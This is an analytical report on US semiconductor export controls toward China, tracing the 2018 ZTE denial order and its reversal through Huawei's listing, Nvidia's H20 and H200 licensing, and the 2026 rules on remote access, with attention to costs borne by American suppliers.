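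If lifting the ban was a concession in a trade bargain, the United States got little in return. It put 25% duties on $34 billion of Chinese goods on 6 July, China retaliated, and BIS lifted the ban a week later anyway. The trade talks could still have been a motive in May, because by July the settlement already committed BIS to end the ban once ZTE had paid.

The suppliers' losses are the least likely of the possible causes of the reversal. Trump mentioned them only after he had announced it and been criticized, and in his fullest statement they came second, introduced with "also". The losses were modest, and many of the sales were only delayed. They probably made the decision easier to defend, since "American companies" was a better justification to American critics than "jobs in China". They may also have influenced the decision in private, but nothing on the public record suggests that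 Trump would have kept the ban if ZTE had bought its parts elsewhere. However, the ban would not have shut ZTE down in that case, and Xi would have had less reason to ask for relief.

### The case against trading away a penalty

According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), Trump acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. His critics in Congress made two separate objections. The first was that ZTE threatened security. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied to Trump's first post that the intelligence agencies considered ZTE's technology and phones a major cyber threat. The second was that ZTE had broken the settlement and should bear the agreed penalty whatever China offered. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that letting ZTE survive would tell Xi "that we are weak negotiators" (Bloomberg, 2018).

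A former Obama administration official quoted by Good Authority made the enforcement objection most clearly. The official warned that other governments would learn to impose a tariff or close a market, then offer to reverse the move in exchange for leniency in a criminal or regulatory case. Every American penalty would become negotiable, and foreign governments could use American companies abroad as leverage. When the government restricted Huawei in May 2019, some national security officials feared that Trump would bargain away those restrictions too (Fortune, 2019).

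The administration denied that it had been lenient. Ross argued that a huge fine and the continuing power to put ZTE out of business would be a "very, very powerful deterrent to other bad actors". Navarro promised that ZTE would "be shut down" after one more offence. Trump pointed out that his own administration, not an earlier one, had closed ZTE.

Ross had a point about the size of the penalty. A company that considers lying to BIS now knows that it could lose three months of business, its board and $1 billion. His answer is weaker against the objection about foreign governments, because ZTE's relief depended on a request from China's president, Xi Jinping, as well as on its payment. ZTE had also been under a suspended denial order when it sent the second of its false letters in July 2017, so a threat of this kind had already failed once. The new threat would work better only if ZTE believed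 that the next US president Xi called would refuse his request.

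## How did the cost to US firms enter later debates over chip controls?

American chip companies kept arguing after 2018 that export controls hurt them, but they mostly cited later cases rather than ZTE. The two main ones were Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019, and Nvidia, which has needed licences to sell its best AI chips to China since 2022. ZTE came up again in July 2026, when documents showed that one of its units had permission to buy Nvidia chips.

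### Huawei's suppliers

BIS listed Huawei on 16 May 2019 and said it would presume against granting licences. Four days later it issued a 90-day temporary general licence, which it renewed until August 2020. This let companies maintain the networks and phones that Huawei had already sold, but not supply parts for new products. The ZTE order had no such exemption. Suppliers could also apply for individual licences, which the ZTE order had all but ruled out, and some got them. Intel and Qualcomm sold laptop and phone chips to Huawei under licence until the Commerce Department revoked their licences in May 2024.

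Acacia, which had lost the most in 2018, was much less exposed this time. Acacia Communications (2019) told investors that Huawei had provided less than 1.5% of its 2018 revenue and that the effect on the current quarter would be "de minimis". The statement does not name ZTE, but the risks it lists include an end to "concentrated purchases by its customers in China", which describes the ZTE ban's effect on Acacia well.

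Lumentum, by contrast, had sold ZTE almost nothing, but by early 2019 it owned Oclaro and got about 18% of its revenue from Huawei. After Huawei was listed, Lumentum cut its forecast for the next quarter by roughly $30 million. Broadcom cut its forecast for the year by $2 billion, although it had sold Huawei only about $900 million of goods the year before. It blamed both the listing and customers' general caution during the trade dispute, so the $2 billion doesn't measure the cost of the listing alone.

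The memory maker Micron stopped shipping to Huawei, but resumed some sales within weeks because it concluded that certain chips it made abroad were not subject to the EAR. The same exception had applied to ZTE in 2018. In 2020 BIS narrowed the exception for Huawei by extending the rules to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment or software.

### The industry's argument

The industry says that Chinese customers buy a large share of American chips, and that US chip companies as a whole spend nearly a fifth of their revenue on research. It argues that a company that loses its Chinese sales therefore cuts research, makes worse products, and starts to lose customers in other countries too. Meanwhile, the foreign competitors that took over its Chinese customers have more to spend.

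When a buyer designs out US parts, replacing them so that US controls cannot cut it off, US suppliers' losses last longer than the control. Buyers that BIS has not listed may do this as a precaution. Huawei did it quickly. Fomalhaut, a Japanese firm that takes electronics apart, found no American parts in a version of the Mate 30, a phone Huawei launched four months after the listing. Even the radio chips, which Skyworks and Qorvo had supplied for earlier phones, came from Huawei's own chip subsidiary or from non-American makers. Huawei had been designing chips for 15 years, so few other Chinese companies could have done this as fast.

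The link between revenue and research is less certain. Acacia kept up its research spending when ZTE's orders fell, and a company that fears losing its lead may spend more. The argument is strongest for a long ban that removes a large share of revenue, but the ZTE ban was short.

### The Boston Consulting Group's forecast

In *How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership* (2020), Varas and Varadarajan of the Boston Consulting Group estimated the cost to American chip firms. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would bear the losses, supported the study. Varas and Varadarajan started from 2018, when American firms had about $226 billion in chip revenue and 48% of the world market, and estimated how those figures would change over three to five years in two scenarios.

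| | US keeps the existing Entity List restrictions | US bans all chip sales to Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in US firms' revenue | 16%, about $36 billion | 37%, about $83 billion |
| US share of the world market | 40% | 30% |

In a 2020 report, Boston Consulting Group expected lost revenue from restrictions on trade with China to eliminate between 15,000 and 40,000 skilled jobs in the US semiconductor industry. It thought that under a full ban on chip sales to China, South Korea would overtake the United States within a few years and China might lead in the long run. As evidence of existing harm, it mainly cited the 2018 tariffs and Huawei's addition to the US Entity List rather than the ZTE ban.

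The milder scenario forecast a decline in American firms' share of the world market, which has not happened. They still had about half of the market in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's own figures, although the government had tightened the controls considerably by then. The controls may still have been costly, because BIS granted many licences and demand for chips surged, first in the pandemic and then with AI. American firms might have done even better without the restrictions.

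### Measured effects on suppliers

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues measured the past effects of export controls on American suppliers instead of forecasting them. They used a commercial database of supplier relationships to find American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its control lists. They compared these firms with similar American firms whose customers BIS had not listed, before and after each listing.

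The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than the market's movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion. Relative to the comparison firms, the suppliers' revenue later fell by 8.6%, their employment by 7% and their profitability by 25%. Suppliers also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and the economists found no sign that they replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

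The revenue and employment figures are better evidence of harm than the $130 billion loss in market value, because share prices can recover, as Acacia's did after the ZTE ban. The study covers listings, which usually last for years, so its averages would overstate the effect of a three-month denial order like ZTE's. These averages better indicate what an American supplier would have lost if Trump had left the ban in place.

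### Replies to the industry

Neither study puts a value on security, which is the purpose of the controls, so a finding that suppliers lost 8.6% of their revenue can't show whether a control was worthwhile. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accepts much of the commercial case against controls but still supports them. The Ripon Society (2026) reports him as saying that Congress had no business telling chip companies where to sell, but that AI chips were an exception because they were essential to "our military dominance".

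Supporters of controls also argue that a seller loses little when chips are scarce, because other customers will buy the chips that China cannot. Mast wants American and allied companies to get the best chips first and "not to have to compete with Chinese companies" for them, according to MeriTalk. Lumentum's full order book in 2018 gives this argument some support, but the argument is weaker for goods made for one customer or one country.

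China's government was also trying to replace foreign chips before any of these controls. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and set domestic production targets in its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. American suppliers would therefore have lost some Chinese sales without the controls. The controls probably sped up the losses, because they gave private Chinese companies a commercial reason to buy domestic parts that were more expensive or less capable. Neither side has a good way to separate the losses caused by the controls from those caused by Chinese policy.

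### Nvidia's H20

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and by 2025 its main product for China was the H20. That April the government required a licence for the H20 too. Three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), so the interruption lasted almost exactly as long as the ZTE ban had.

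Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and for purchases it could not cancel. It also said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s before the end of April and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The table shows Nvidia's sales to China under these rules and its total revenue. The last row's figures come from NVIDIA and from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

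| Quarter ending | Sales to China of the chips in dispute | Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion (H20) | $44.1 billion |
| July 2025 | None | $46.7 billion |
| October 2025 | About $50 million (H20) | $57.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion (H200 and related chips) | $115.8 billion |

ZTE bought more from Acacia after the ban than just before it, whereas Nvidia's Chinese customers mostly did not resume buying the H20. Chinese officials had raised security concerns about the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia also reversed a smaller share of its write-off than Acacia did, at least at first. In the quarter after the charge, it reversed only $180 million, which came from selling some H20s to a customer outside China.

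Permanent losses are therefore much clearer in Nvidia's case than in ZTE's, but Nvidia's revenue still doubled in the year to October 2026. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57%. The feared cycle of lost sales and shrinking research budgets has not begun at Nvidia. The company might still have earned more with full access to China, which Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, valued at about $50 billion a year. The size of any extra earnings depends on how many more chips its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, could have made.

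### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne reports that the decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. Unlike in 2018, there is a public record of a supplier lobbying for relief, but Xi's involvement makes it just as hard to tell whether he or the supplier had more influence.

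In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply available to American customers, so the argument about scarce chips became a condition of the licence. They also had to show that the buyer screened its own customers and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips. Mast warned at a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later, his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips, despite opposition in the White House, according to Roll Call (2026).

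Mast published BIS's licensing records on 19 November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the tables list 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, had approval for at least 300,000 chips, including 75,000 each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

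The tables, dated 11 May, mark the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped", so they don't record sales. Some of the reaction overlooked this. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that firms the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies had received over 30% of the chips sent to China (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). The four such firms that press reports name, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, so his figure matches the share BIS approved rather than a share of deliveries.

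Chinese purchases followed slowly and only in part. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It was approving imports case by case and requiring companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland, while Chinese-made chips took over the market, as James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

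In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne cites. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales for the quarter is unlikely to have included all of them, because that would mean a price of $4,000 for a chip that normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Unless the report is wrong, most of the chips must have been sold in other quarters or been stock that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold.

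On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang a week earlier, said without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast.

### ZTE as a licensed buyer

ZTE Kangxun, one of the two companies named in the April 2018 order, was among the companies with permission to buy H200s, according to Hindustan Times' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* (2026). ZTE's ten-year probation runs until 2028, so BIS licensed it to buy some of the most sensitive American chips while it could still face a denial order. Press reports from July do not give the number of chips ZTE could buy or show whether it received any.

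AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) names ZTE among the new buyers but does not mention the 2018 ban. At the hearing it covers, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, raised an objection also made in 2018, saying that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". The Commerce Department had held off on adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to the Entity List because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. As in 2018, diplomacy seems to have limited the controls more than any estimate of their cost to American sellers did.

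### The argument in late 2026

The industry's argument has changed little. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in January 2025 that the Biden administration's planned worldwide licensing system for AI chips would hand markets to foreign competitors. In April 2026 Huang said that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). ZTE's suppliers could have made the same argument about losing one customer rather than a whole market.

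Nvidia has been more cautious since Huang left. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognized that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). The cost is also easier to dismiss now. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error", and the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

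But Nvidia depends on Chinese customers for more than its licensed sales. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of its revenue, or some $11 billion. The $8.6 billion beyond the licensed sales may include products that need no licence and chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

BIS restricted that second kind of business on 16 November. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a Chinese-headquartered company with more computing power than about 760 H200s provide. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get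 a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption protects American cloud companies and leaves Nvidia and AMD some customers in those countries, so more of the cost should fall on foreign data centres than under a plain ban. The rule also exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, a large commercial use of AI chips.

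The cost to the chip makers depends on whether other customers want the chips that these data centres can no longer buy. Nvidia's latest results cannot show this, because the quarter ended three weeks before BIS issued the rule.
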